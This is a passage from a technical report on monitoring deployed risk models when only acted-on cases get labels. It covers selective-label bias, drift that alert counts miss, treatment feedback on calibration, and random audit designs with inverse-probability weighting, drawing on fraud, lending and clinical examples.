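The denominator includes the unaudited cases, so errors in the audited region alone must exceed the total that the operator tolerates for the whole system before the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the operator in the worked example tolerates errors in 4.5% of cases, or 450 a day. At the start there are 395 errors a day, which is within the limit. Drift B raises the total to about 490, which exceeds the limit, but only 300 of these errors are among the acted-on cases. Since 300 is less than 450, the operator cannot detect the excess.

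The proof uses a second system that has the same inputs and scores as the first, and the same outcomes above the threshold, but no events below it. Its only errors are the 300 needless actions, so it is safe by the operator's standard. The monitor receives exactly the same data from both systems, so it is as likely to raise a false alarm about the safe system as a correct one about the drifted system. A monitor that rarely gives false alarms must therefore rarely detect the drift.

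The other half of the proof covers what happens above the limit. A safe system could not keep producing data in which 470 of the 500 actions were needless, because its errors in one region can't outnumber its errors overall. With such data, new labels would add evidence at an average rate of at least kl(r, τ) per case, where r is the share of all cases that are errors inside the audited region. The monitor would eventually raise an alarm, but by then the event rate among acted-on cases would have fallen from 40% to 6%.

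If the operator's limit applies only to misses, auditing the acted-on cases can never detect a rise in misses. Misses occur only among cases that were not acted on, so the audited count is always zero.

A system with no misses among 9,500 cases is arguably unrealistic, and an operator might be confident that at least 95 misses occur every day. A safe system could then have at most 355 needless actions, so the monitor could detect any number above 355, rather than only those above 450. It would still not detect drift B, which leaves needless actions at 300.

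The same construction shows that acted-on data can never rule out perfect calibration below the threshold. If all outcomes above the threshold stay as they are and events below it occur exactly as often as the scores predict, the model is perfectly calibrated there and the acted-on data are unchanged. No test on acted-on labels can distinguish this model from one whose low scores are wrong by a factor of two or a hundred. To conclude anything about the low scores, the operator needs labels from below the threshold or an assumption that errors on the two sides change together. Drift B violates that assumption.

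### Biased labels and missing labels

Statisticians call labels "selective" when the way a case gets its label depends on the case. The term covers two different problems, and Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, ran a simulation that helps to separate them. They generated 10,000 cases with two features and gave the model the exact formula for each case's event probability, so it was perfectly calibrated. They then hid some of the labels in five different ways. The table also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, which had a true value of 0.84.

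| Cases that get a label | AUROC on labelled cases | Calibration on labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with scores near 0.5 | 0.68 | Correct, but imprecise for very high and very low scores |
| Mostly easy cases, with scores far from 0.5 | 0.91 | Correct, but imprecise near 0.5 |
| All non-events and half the events | 0.84 | Scores look too high |
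| All events and half the non-events | 0.84 | Scores look too low |

In the second and third rows, the features alone determine a case's chance of getting a label. Among cases with the same features, the labelled ones are a random sample, so their event rate is right on average. Some score ranges have fewer labelled cases, so the estimates there are less certain. AUROC is misleading in these rows because it depends on the mix of easy and hard cases.

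The last two rows reverse the pattern. Take 100 cases with a score of 0.40, of which 40 are events. If every non-event but only half the events get a label, the analyst has 60 non-events and 20 events, an event rate of 25%. If every event but only half the non-events get one, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. In general,

odds among labelled cases = true odds × (label rate for events / label rate for non-events)

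The odds halve in the first case and double in the second. The "shift down" and "shift up" CUSUM charts are set to detect these same shifts, so each selection would cause a false alarm on one of them, even though the model is perfect.

Biased labels can also hide miscalibration. Corbin and colleagues point out that a model trained on labels selected by outcome can look well calibrated on other labels selected the same way, even though its scores are wrong for the full population.

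The reassuring result for the second and third rows depends on the simulated model having used every feature that predicted the outcome, which left no further information for the selection to use. Real selection often does use further information, as when the analyst dismissed harmless-looking cases. For calibration to hold among labelled cases, the score must capture whatever the features behind the selection reveal about the outcome, even if those features were recorded.

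A threshold is an extreme form of selection by features, because the chance of a label is 1 above it and 0 below. In the simulation, even the rarest kinds of case had some chance of a label, so Corbin and colleagues could correct all the biased figures with inverse-probability weighting. That correction can't work below a threshold, where the weight would be 1 divided by 0 and there are no labelled cases to apply it to.

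An operator can find score ranges without labels by counting the labels in each range, but a count can't reveal selection bias. A biased range may hold thousands of labels, and collecting more in the same way only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, note that lenders usually can't tell from their data whether hidden factors affected the selection. One of their examples is a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't use.

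Kozodoi and colleagues could also measure the consequences, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. When the researchers used only normally accepted loans to estimate how well a model would rank all applicants, their AUROC estimates were typically off by 0.12. The error fell to 0.01 when they filled in the refused applicants' outcomes with random draws based on earlier scores. This method works well for judging a new model in stable conditions, but it would not reveal drift B, because it treats the low scores as accurate.

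Selection can also make a good model look worse. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford patient records to flag laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. When doctors skip these tests, the easiest cases have no labels and the hard ones remain, as in the second row of the table. In simulated use, AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below its true value. Because this could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that works, the researchers suggest withholding some alerts at random.

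### Drifts that the alert count can and can't reveal

The number of alerts a day is the easiest figure to monitor because it requires no labels. Three hypothetical changes to the worked example show how useful it is.

| Change | Actions a day | Event rate among acted-on cases | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40% | 95 |
| New kind of case with low scores (drift B) | 500 | 40% | about 190 |
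| Scores of a random fifth of acted-on cases fall below the threshold after a data feed fails | 400 | 40% | 135 |
| Event rate rises from 1% to 3% in a group of 1,000 cases not acted on | 500 | 40% | 115 |

The mean score among acted-on cases stays at 0.40 in every row, so a calibration monitor that checks only those cases would detect none of these changes. Only the failed data feed shows up in the alert count.

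#### New kinds of case

Alerts depend on scores, so a new kind of event that gets low scores doesn't change the number of alerts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tests this on credit data. When only the outcomes changed, every measure that used no labels, including the distribution of scores, was identical to its baseline in all the periods tested. This follows logically, since a measure calculated only from inputs and scores can't change when both stay the same.

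Fraud is especially prone to such changes because fraudsters look for schemes that get through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) adds that they sometimes retry old schemes to check whether the system still catches them. A scheme that failed last year can therefore return after the operator has stopped looking for it.

The alert count rises when the model gives the new cases high scores. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic and which was then out of use for a time. That increase was noticeable without labels. But a surge in alerts is mostly a sign of needless actions, and the cases behind drift B produce no alerts.

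#### Scores that slide below the threshold

In one well-documented example, an American cancer centre has used a model since January 2019 to estimate each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. When the estimate is 10% or more, the model prompts the clinician to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments before and during the pandemic.

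| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Appointments without recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Share of deaths the model missed | 41.0% | 57.5% |

Patients were having fewer blood tests, and the model relied on the results. In the later period, the mean score was 14.0% for patients with recent tests and only 1.5% for those without. Some of this difference may be real, since healthier patients need fewer tests. But testing was below the level expected from pre-pandemic patterns while overall mortality was similar, so a lack of results had probably become a less reliable sign of good health.

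The alert count would have helped here, because the share of appointments flagged fell by nearly a fifth after adjustment for earlier trends. An operator would still have had to find out whether the patients had become healthier or the scores less accurate, and the deaths that could settle this took up to six months to occur.

According to the journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. A model can miss more events and stay calibrated if it loses information. For example, a model might correctly give 200 patients a 0.30 risk of death and another 800 a risk of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would flag 60 of the 76 patients who will die. If half the patients in each group then lost their test results, the model would give them the average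 risk, 0.076. That is below the threshold, so the system would flag only 30 of the 76. But 0.076 is the correct risk for those patients as a group, so a calibration monitor would not detect a problem even if it had every label.

The alert count cannot reveal a problem when the operator fixes it in advance, as in the card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. In the example of the failed data feed, a system that always acts on the 500 highest scores would fill the 100 empty places with cases below 0.20, so the count would stay at 500 but the lowest score acted on would drop. An operator with a fixed quota should therefore record that score every day.

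Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a quota of this kind in the US Veterans Health Administration. The administration's algorithm ranks more than five million patients by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and several offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. From 2016 to 2020, the share of flagged patients who went on to have one of these events fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Monitoring could have detected this fall from the labels of flagged patients alone, but not from the number of flags.

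Checking only the predictions that trigger action works reasonably well in this case. The share of patients with events fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the algorithm caught about 48% of those patients in both years. Kolla and colleagues estimate that it identified about 3,500 fewer patients with events in 2020 than it would have at the previous year's rate, but the data are also compatible with no decline.

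#### A subgroup that gets worse

In the last row of the table of hypothetical changes, the event rate triples in a group of 1,000 cases, yet the rate among all cases not acted on rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%. If the scores in that group don't change, neither does the number of alerts, so counting alerts by group wouldn't reveal the increase.

Davis and colleagues followed groups of patients for ten years. They trained models on operations in veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them on almost 1.6 million later operations. For pneumonia, the share of patients who did not develop it and whom the model left unflagged fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibrating the model for the whole population improved the results for both groups but did not close the gap.

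The total number of alerts would probably have risen in this case, because more healthy patients were above the threshold. Separate counts for each group could have shown that one group was affected more, which the total alone wouldn't have shown.

The evidence on calibration itself is mixed. Davis and colleagues found that differences in calibration between Black and White patients were mostly stable. In the pneumonia model, calibration deteriorated for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The study had outcomes for patients on both sides of the threshold. An operator with labels only for flagged patients could not make most of these comparisons.

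#### Retraining on acted-on labels alone

Retraining, the standard remedy for drift, can only correct errors that appear in the training data. If the operator in the worked example retrains the model every month on acted-on cases, the new fraud scheme never enters the data, so retraining does not teach the model to score it higher. Adding the unchecked cases as non-events would be worse, because each day's data would then include about 95 frauds from the new scheme labeled as harmless.

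Kozodoi and colleagues tested the equivalent shortcut in lending, which is to assume that every refused applicant would have defaulted. This method did worst of the ten training methods they compared on Monedo's data. Its AUROC was 0.67 on the randomly approved loans, compared with 0.80 for a model that ignored refused applicants.

They also simulated 500 rounds of lending in which the lender accepts applicants with low scores, observes who repays, and retrains on everyone accepted so far. They measured the share of bad loans among the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores. This share was about 1.4% when judged on previously accepted applicants, but about 21% among new applicants.

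The simulated model's results improved gradually as it was retrained on more data, but its bad-loan rate remained about six percentage points higher on average than that of a model trained on every applicant's outcome. The simulated population never changed, so this gap reflects the effect of selective labels, not drift. A real lender in this position would probably take the steady improvement as a sign that retraining was working.

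The alert count is hard to interpret after retraining. In the simulation, the model trained on accepted applicants gave more optimistic scores than the model trained on everyone, so a lender with a fixed threshold would have approved more loans. But a team that installs a new model expects the count to change, and it may adjust the threshold to keep the workload constant, which removes the change that could have revealed the problem.

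## Can the checked predictions mislead when acting changes the outcome?

Even when every case acted on has a label, the labels can mislead if the action changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a score of 0.20 or more. The score estimates the risk of a complication without treatment, and treatment prevents half of all complications. If the model is accurate, 40 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.40 would have a complication without treatment. With treatment only 20 do, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

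If the true risk of these patients then doubles to 80%, treatment brings it down to 40%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, although its scores are half what they should be. For treated patients,

observed event rate = risk without treatment × (1 − share of events prevented)

| What has changed | Risk without treatment | Share of events prevented | Observed event rate | How a score of 0.40 looks |
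|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 1/2 | 20% | Much too high |
| True risk has doubled | 80% | 1/2 | 40% | Correct |
| Treatment has stopped working | 40% | 0 | 40% | Correct |
| Treatment has improved | 40% | 3/4 | 10% | Even further too high |

The complication rate among treated patients depends on both their risk without treatment and the treatment's effect, so labels from these patients alone can't separate the two. If the untreated risk doubles, or if a treatment that had halved the risk stops working, patients have twice as many complications as before, while calibration seems to improve. The data are identical in both cases, although the first calls for a better model and the second for a better treatment.

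*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure stays up and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result. They consider a model that was calibrated on past patients and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. Once the hospital uses the model to choose whom to treat, the model stays calibrated only if, for every kind of patient, either treatment stays the same or it has no effect. They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. The proof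 assumes that nothing else changes, so it doesn't cover a doubled risk that happens to cancel the effect of treatment. In neither situation is good calibration after deployment a reason for confidence.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look better while harming patients. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner as a result, so the model separates long from short survivors more clearly than before.

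### Recalibration that stops needed treatment

Suppose treating a patient costs 1 unit and a complication costs 10. Treatment prevents half of all complications, so for a patient with risk p it saves 5p units on average, which covers the cost of treatment when p is at least 0.20. The hospital treats 500 patients a day, and the model is accurate.

| Score | Patients a day | Complications without treatment | Complications with treatment | Observed event rate |
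|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 45 | 15% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 55 | 27.5% |

An analyst who sees only the scores and the observed rates would conclude that every score is twice what it should be. If the analyst halves them, the scores of 300 patients drop to 0.15 and the hospital stops treating those patients. These patients then have 90 complications a day, up from 45. The hospital saves 300 units on treatment but loses 450 to the extra complications.

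A monitor that checks only treated patients would seem to confirm the correction. The 200 patients the hospital still treats now have a score of 0.275, which matches their event rate of 27.5%. The other 300 have a score of 0.15 but an event rate of 30%, and nobody checks them. If the hospital did check them, it would raise their scores and resume treatment, and the next recalibration could start the cycle again. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites earlier research showing that naive updates can make a model worse when its predictions influence outcomes.

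Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a model's measured performance can fall sharply even when the model hasn't changed. Using a published model based on health records, they simulated doctors treating additional patients because the model had flagged them. As these treatments became more common and more effective, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. Treatment prevents events among the flagged patients, so most of the remaining events are among patients with low scores. They warn that a hospital could respond by updating or even abandoning a model that works.

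Health services already face this problem when they replace a model. Family doctors in Scotland can see and may act on scores from version 3 of SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* therefore lists the influence of predictions on outcomes as a practical issue in introducing version 4.

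### Actions that reveal an outcome and actions that change it

A preventive treatment can change the outcome the model predicted, because the event it targets hasn't happened yet. Fraud reviews and biopsies don't usually have this problem because they only reveal the outcome. A payment is already fraudulent or genuine when an analyst opens the case, and a biopsy doesn't change whether a nodule is cancerous.

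Whether an action can change the label depends on how the label is defined as well as on the action. Suppose a bank freezes a card after a suspicious payment. The freeze doesn't change a label that records whether that payment was fraudulent. But if the label records whether anyone commits fraud with the card in the following week, the freeze may change the label by preventing that fraud.

| Source of the labels | If the action only reveals the outcome | If the action changes the outcome |
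|---|---|---|
| Acted-on cases | Calibration above the threshold | Event rate after the action |
| Other cases | Calibration below the threshold | Calibration below the threshold |

The table assumes that the score alone decides which cases the system acts on. Under that assumption, only the labels of cases below the threshold show what happens without the action. If the action changes the outcome, an operator who checks only acted-on cases therefore has no direct evidence about calibration at any score.

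Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, explain that statisticians usually treat unverified diagnoses as missing data and altered outcomes as a question of cause and effect. The two problems have mostly separate literatures, although many of the methods are similar. Feng and colleagues also describe labels that depend on the decisions of people who know the model's score. For example, hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom an algorithm has marked as high-risk, which would make high scores look more accurate than they are.

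Labels from treated patients become more useful if the model also predicts the risk *with* treatment, because an operator can compare that prediction directly with what happens to those patients. But the decision to treat depends on the difference between the risks with and without treatment. If a model predicts 40% without treatment and 20% with it, an operator can use labels from treated patients to check the 20% but not the 40%.

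### Monitoring untreated patients

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor for models that predict what will happen under standard care. Performativity is the influence of predictions on the outcomes they predict. The paper's example is TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock if the patient gets no additional treatment. Doctors don't follow such scores strictly, so some high-risk patients receive only standard care, and the monitor can use their outcomes.

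Tracking the model's error rate among untreated patients can cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.10, another 1,000 have a score of 0.40, and both scores are accurate. The model predicts "no event" for any score below 0.50, so every event in these groups counts as an error.

| Doctors' behaviour | Untreated, score 0.10 | Untreated, score 0.40 | Error rate among the untreated |
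|---|---|---|---|
| They trust the model and treat 80% of the higher group and none of the lower | 1,000 | 200 | 15% |
| They lose trust and treat 20% of each group | 800 | 800 | 25% |

The error rate rises from 15% to 25% even though the model is as accurate as before. Feng and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation in which doctors' trust changed partway through. A CUSUM chart of the error rate raised far too many false alarms. A change in trust in the other direction can also hide a real decline in the model's accuracy.

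In the example, the event rate for each score stays at 10% and 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor a conditional quantity, the event rate without treatment among patients with a given score:

E[Y(0) | score = q]

Here Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have under standard care, and q is any score. The monitor estimates this curve from untreated patients and tests whether it changes. It controls false alarms if either of two assumptions holds.

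- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This is true if doctors rely only on the score and chance. If they also consider age, for example, the monitor can compare patients with the same score and age.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting bias at each score must stay the same over time. Suppose the true risk at a score of 0.40 is 40%, but doctors pick out the sicker patients for treatment, so the untreated have an event rate of 30%. If that rate later rises to 45%, the true risk must have risen to 55%. The monitor can detect the 15-point change without knowing the true level.

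Neither assumption requires estimating each patient's chance of treatment. Inverse-probability weighting does, and it fails when treatment depends only on a threshold, as *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) also notes. The conditional monitor still controls false alarms in that situation, but it can't detect changes above the threshold because every patient there is treated. A monitor that covers only acted-on cases instead misses changes below the threshold.

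The gap widens as doctors trust the model more. In the simulations, doctors with medium trust treated 70% of patients with a score of 0.70, and doctors with high trust treated more than 99%. When calibration declined most at high scores, greater trust delayed detection. Under high trust, a chart using inverse-probability weighting never detected the decline, even though it had the exact treatment probabilities. Trust made little difference when calibration also declined at low scores, where most patients remained untreated.

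Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when selection bias changes. In the worst case, doctors began to give weight to an unrecorded risk factor just as calibration declined, and the monitor's chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. The researchers consider this timing unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But a doctor who notices bad predictions may well start to rely on other information soon afterwards.

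The group then applied the method to records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019. They used 200 patients to establish its initial calibration and started the simulated monitoring in mid-December 2019. Patients counted as treated if they had received at least two of the listed anti-nausea drugs. With the false alarm rate set at 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020.

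Feng and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, the virus had affected many patients' health, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The third is a problem because the analysis assumed conditional exchangeability. If the department changed how it chose patients for extra drugs, the event rate among untreated patients could change even if the underlying risk did not. Nobody knows when calibration actually declined, so the alarm can't be used to measure detection delay.

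They also ran a version that retrained the model after every 10 patients and monitored it from October 2020. The monitoring raised no alarm, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not far above chance.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* compares several monitors on a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or arrange no extra care. The model predicts the risk under each option.

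The hospital judges the model by its positive predictive value, the share of patients predicted to return who do return, and its negative predictive value, the share predicted to stay out of hospital who do stay out. If follow-up works and goes mainly to high-risk patients, the observed positive predictive value is too low, and the observed negative predictive value is too high because the patients left without follow-up are mostly low-risk.

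Feng and colleagues combined three criteria for an alarm with two sources of data. Doctors choose the treatment themselves in one source, while in the other the treatment is picked at random, with known probabilities that favour the model's recommendation.

| Reason for an alarm | What randomised data require | What data from doctors' choices require |
|---|---|---|
| The average predictive values fall too low | Some chance of either treatment for every patient | The same, plus recorded information that accounts for doctors' choices and an initial study of those choices |
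| The predictive values fall too low in a chosen subgroup | The same as for the average values | The same as for the average values |
| Scores are too extreme in any subgroup | No further assumptions | Recorded information that accounts for doctors' choices |

The simulations covered 12 settings, each with a sudden change after 500 time points. The change raised or lowered risks by 10 or 20 percentage points, under one treatment or the other. It affected everyone, a subgroup that the monitors tracked, or a subgroup that only partly matched the tracked ones. Each monitor had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points.

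Of the six monitors, those that checked for overly extreme scores were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be largest when the change was small or affected few patients. Whether monitoring average predictive values worked better than monitoring subgroups depended on how widespread the change was and whether it matched a tracked subgroup.

A seventh monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest when the change affected everyone but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed was partly accidental, because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, leaving the monitor close to an alarm before anything had gone wrong.

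Randomising follow-up sped up detection when risks changed for patients who received it, but slowed detection when risks changed for patients who didn't. Doctors making their own choices chose no follow-up more often than randomisation did, so they produced more of the labels needed to detect changes among patients without follow-up. For the monitors of extreme scores, it made little difference whether the data came from randomisation or doctors' own choices.

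Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to monitor for extreme scores using doctors' ordinary choices. But their simulation favoured this option, because the simulated doctors relied only on the model's predictions and chance, according to the settings in an earlier version, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). If the model predicted that follow-up would cut a patient's risk by 30 points, they arranged it 86% of the time, compared with 65% in the randomised data. Recorded information therefore explained their choices, which is rarely true of real doctors. The method is also sensitive to errors that existed from the start, so an alarm may mean that the model was never well calibrated in some small group.

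### Estimating the effect of the action

Newer work tries to measure how much the action changes outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test of whether predictions affect outcomes at all, which an organisation could run before it deploys a model. It assigns each case a positive or negative prediction at random, lets people respond, and compares the event rates in the two groups. If the rates are α₀ and α₁ and s is their sum, the estimated minimum number of cases per group at the 5% level is

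N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2 × (α₀ − α₁)²)

For a treatment that cuts the event rate from 40% to 20%, this gives about 40 patients per group. If the treatment prevents only a tenth of events, so that the rate falls to 36%, the number rises to about 1,130. With these sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so a careful planner would double them. An effect too small to detect reliably with the available sample can still distort the monitor.

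Ansari and colleagues go further and estimate what the event rate would have been without the model. They object that the conditional monitor gets weaker as doctors' trust grows, just when the distortion is greatest. They also want to know how much performance has changed, which an alarm alone doesn't show. Their correction for flagged patients is

event rate without the model = observed event rate − C / share of patients flagged

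C is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused through additional treatment. In the hospital example, suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 patients, all with a score of 0.40. Nobody received the treatment before the model was introduced, and the treatment lowers flagged patients' risk by 20 percentage points. Then C = −0.20 × 0.05 = −0.01, and the corrected rate is 0.20 + 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.40, which is the true risk.

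In a simulation of a million patients, the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% when the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The corrected value stayed close to the true one. The share of unflagged patients without an event needed no correction, as long as the model influenced doctors only through its alerts.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. Suppose the true risk doubles to 80% and treatment now lowers it by 40 points, so the observed rate rises to 40%. A hospital that still assumes a 20-point reduction gets a corrected rate of 60%, which is high enough to reveal a problem but well below the true risk. If the true risk instead stays at 40% and the treatment stops working, the observed rate is also 40% and the corrected rate is again 60%, so the hospital wrongly blames the model. Ansari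 and colleagues argue that a treatment's effect often stays constant and that a hospital can monitor it separately. They acknowledge that nobody can test whether unrecorded differences between patients have biased the estimate.

Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity, can help separate these explanations. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) uses this method to evaluate a model together with the treatment it triggers. If the threshold is 0.20, the two groups have almost the same risk, but only the patients above it get treated. If the treatment prevents half of all events, the event rate should drop from about 20% just below the threshold to about 10% just above it. If the risk doubles, the rates become about 40% and 20%. If the treatment stops working instead, both are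 about 20%.

The comparison applies only near the threshold, and the treatment may work differently for patients at much higher risk. Changing the threshold can widen the range a little. If it rises from 10% to 15%, for example, patients with a 12% risk are treated before the change but not after. Outcomes from untreated patients below the threshold are still needed, so a hospital that follows up only the patients it treats can't make the comparison.

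## How should the unchecked predictions be sampled?

Few operators can label every case the system did not act on. The simplest sound method is to label a random sample of them.

### A random audit at a known rate

Suppose the operator in the worked example can audit 100 of the 9,500 cases left alone each day. For each case, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the case for audit if the number is below the audit rate π, which here is 100 / 9,500, or about 1.05%. The people and systems whose behaviour the audit measures must not know which cases are selected.

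Let A be 1 for an audited case and 0 for any other, and let Y be the label. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate of the day's misses is

estimated misses = Σ A × Y / π

The sum covers all cases not acted on. Unaudited cases add zero whatever their outcome, so the operator can calculate the sum without knowing their labels. Each miss the auditors find counts as 95.

The estimate is unbiased because every miss adds exactly 1 on average. With probability π the auditors see the miss and it adds 1/π. Otherwise it adds 0, so the average is π × 1/π = 1. A case without an event adds 0 either way. None of this depends on the model's accuracy, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are worthless, and during a drift.

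The same weights give an estimate of calibration in any score band below the threshold. If the band contains N cases with scores S, then

estimated gap = (1 / N) × Σ A × (Y − S) / π

with the sum over the cases in the band. A positive gap means that the scores are too low. If the band covers everything below the threshold, a gap of zero corresponds to the condition for doing nothing.

One day's estimate is very rough. With 95 true misses, the auditors find one a day on average and none on about 37% of days, so on most days the estimate is 0, 95 or 190.

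Random audits that find no misses still put an upper bound on the event rate among unchecked predictions. If that rate is p, the probability that n audits find no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One day with 100 clean audits therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only event rates above 3%, or 285 misses a day. Thirty such days lower the bound to 0.1%, or about 10 misses a day.

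Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows why so many uneventful cases are worth reading. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it flagged were remote according to their text, so checking only those would have made the model look excellent. But it missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

Farahat also audited a group of about 28,500 postings that showed no sign of remote work. None of the 336 that were read were remote, which puts the rate in that group below 0.9%. The group could still contain about 250 remote postings. An earlier, smaller round of reading had given an upper bound of 3.3%, or about 940 postings.

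### Dividing 100 audits between high and low scores

It seems wasteful to spend 95 of every 100 audits on scores below 0.05, where events are rarest. To see how much a different division would help, the operator needs the variance of the estimate. A miss adds 1/π with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of 1/π − 1. With independent draws,

variance of estimated misses = sum over all misses of (1/π − 1)

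At the same rate everywhere, this is 95 × 94 = 8,930. The standard error is the square root, about 94, which is as large as the number of misses itself. Other ways to divide the audits give these results:

| Audits a day, scores 0.05–0.20 (500 cases, 40 misses) | Audits a day, scores below 0.05 (9,000 cases, 55 misses) | Standard error of estimated daily misses |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | About 95 (same rate everywhere) | 94 |
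| 17 | 83 | 84 |
| 50 | 50 | 101 |
| 80 | 20 | 158 |

The best split, called *Neyman allocation*, gives each group audits in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here it reduces the standard error by only 11% compared with a uniform rate, the same reduction that 27% more audits at a uniform rate would give. An operator who intuitively sends most audits to the more suspicious cases gets a larger standard error than one who samples uniformly at random.

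The gain is modest because more than half the misses are among the 9,000 lowest scores, where auditors read about 164 cases to find one. Even under the best split, those misses contribute 84% of the variance. The gain would be large if most misses belonged to a small group the operator could identify in advance. If 90 of the 95 misses had scores between 0.05 and 0.20, the best split would be 50 and 50, with a standard error of 41. Random audits would need about 500 labels a day to match that precision.

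How the audits are split between the bands matters more if the operator wants to check calibration between 0.05 and 0.20. Over 30 days, sampling at a uniform rate gives about 158 labels in that band, and the standard error of its event rate is 2.2 percentage points. Assigning 17 audits a day to the band gives 510 labels and reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, while the lower band's standard error rises only from 0.15 to 0.16 points.

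Drift B is a reason not to move many more audits to higher scores. All its extra misses have scores near 0.01, so each audit moved makes those misses harder to find, and at a 1% rate they already take more than a month to detect.

Neyman allocation also requires the event rates that the audit is meant to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible in monitoring for this reason. An operator can run a small random pilot and use its results to divide the remaining audits. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated this for audits of AI agents' work. Auditing at a uniform rate gave 7.7% more variance than the ideal split. The pilot method gave about the same excess (7.6%) with 20,000 cases and came close to the ideal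 (1.8%) only with 500,000.

Farahat found larger gains in simulated audits of the job postings. A pilot followed by Neyman allocation cut the variance of an estimated pay gap by 21% to 42% compared with a roughly proportional split. With a better labeller, which missed fewer remote jobs, the reduction was 6% to 19%. A good split seems to help most when the model's errors are numerous and concentrated enough for a pilot to find them.

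### Weights, minimum rates and records

The weights are necessary once audit rates differ. With 17 audits among the higher scores and 83 among the lower ones, auditors find about 1.87 misses per 100 audits. Multiplying that rate by 9,500 without weighting would give 177 misses a day, nearly twice the true number and close to the 190 of drift B. With weights, the higher scores contribute 40 on average and the lower scores 55, for the correct total of 95.

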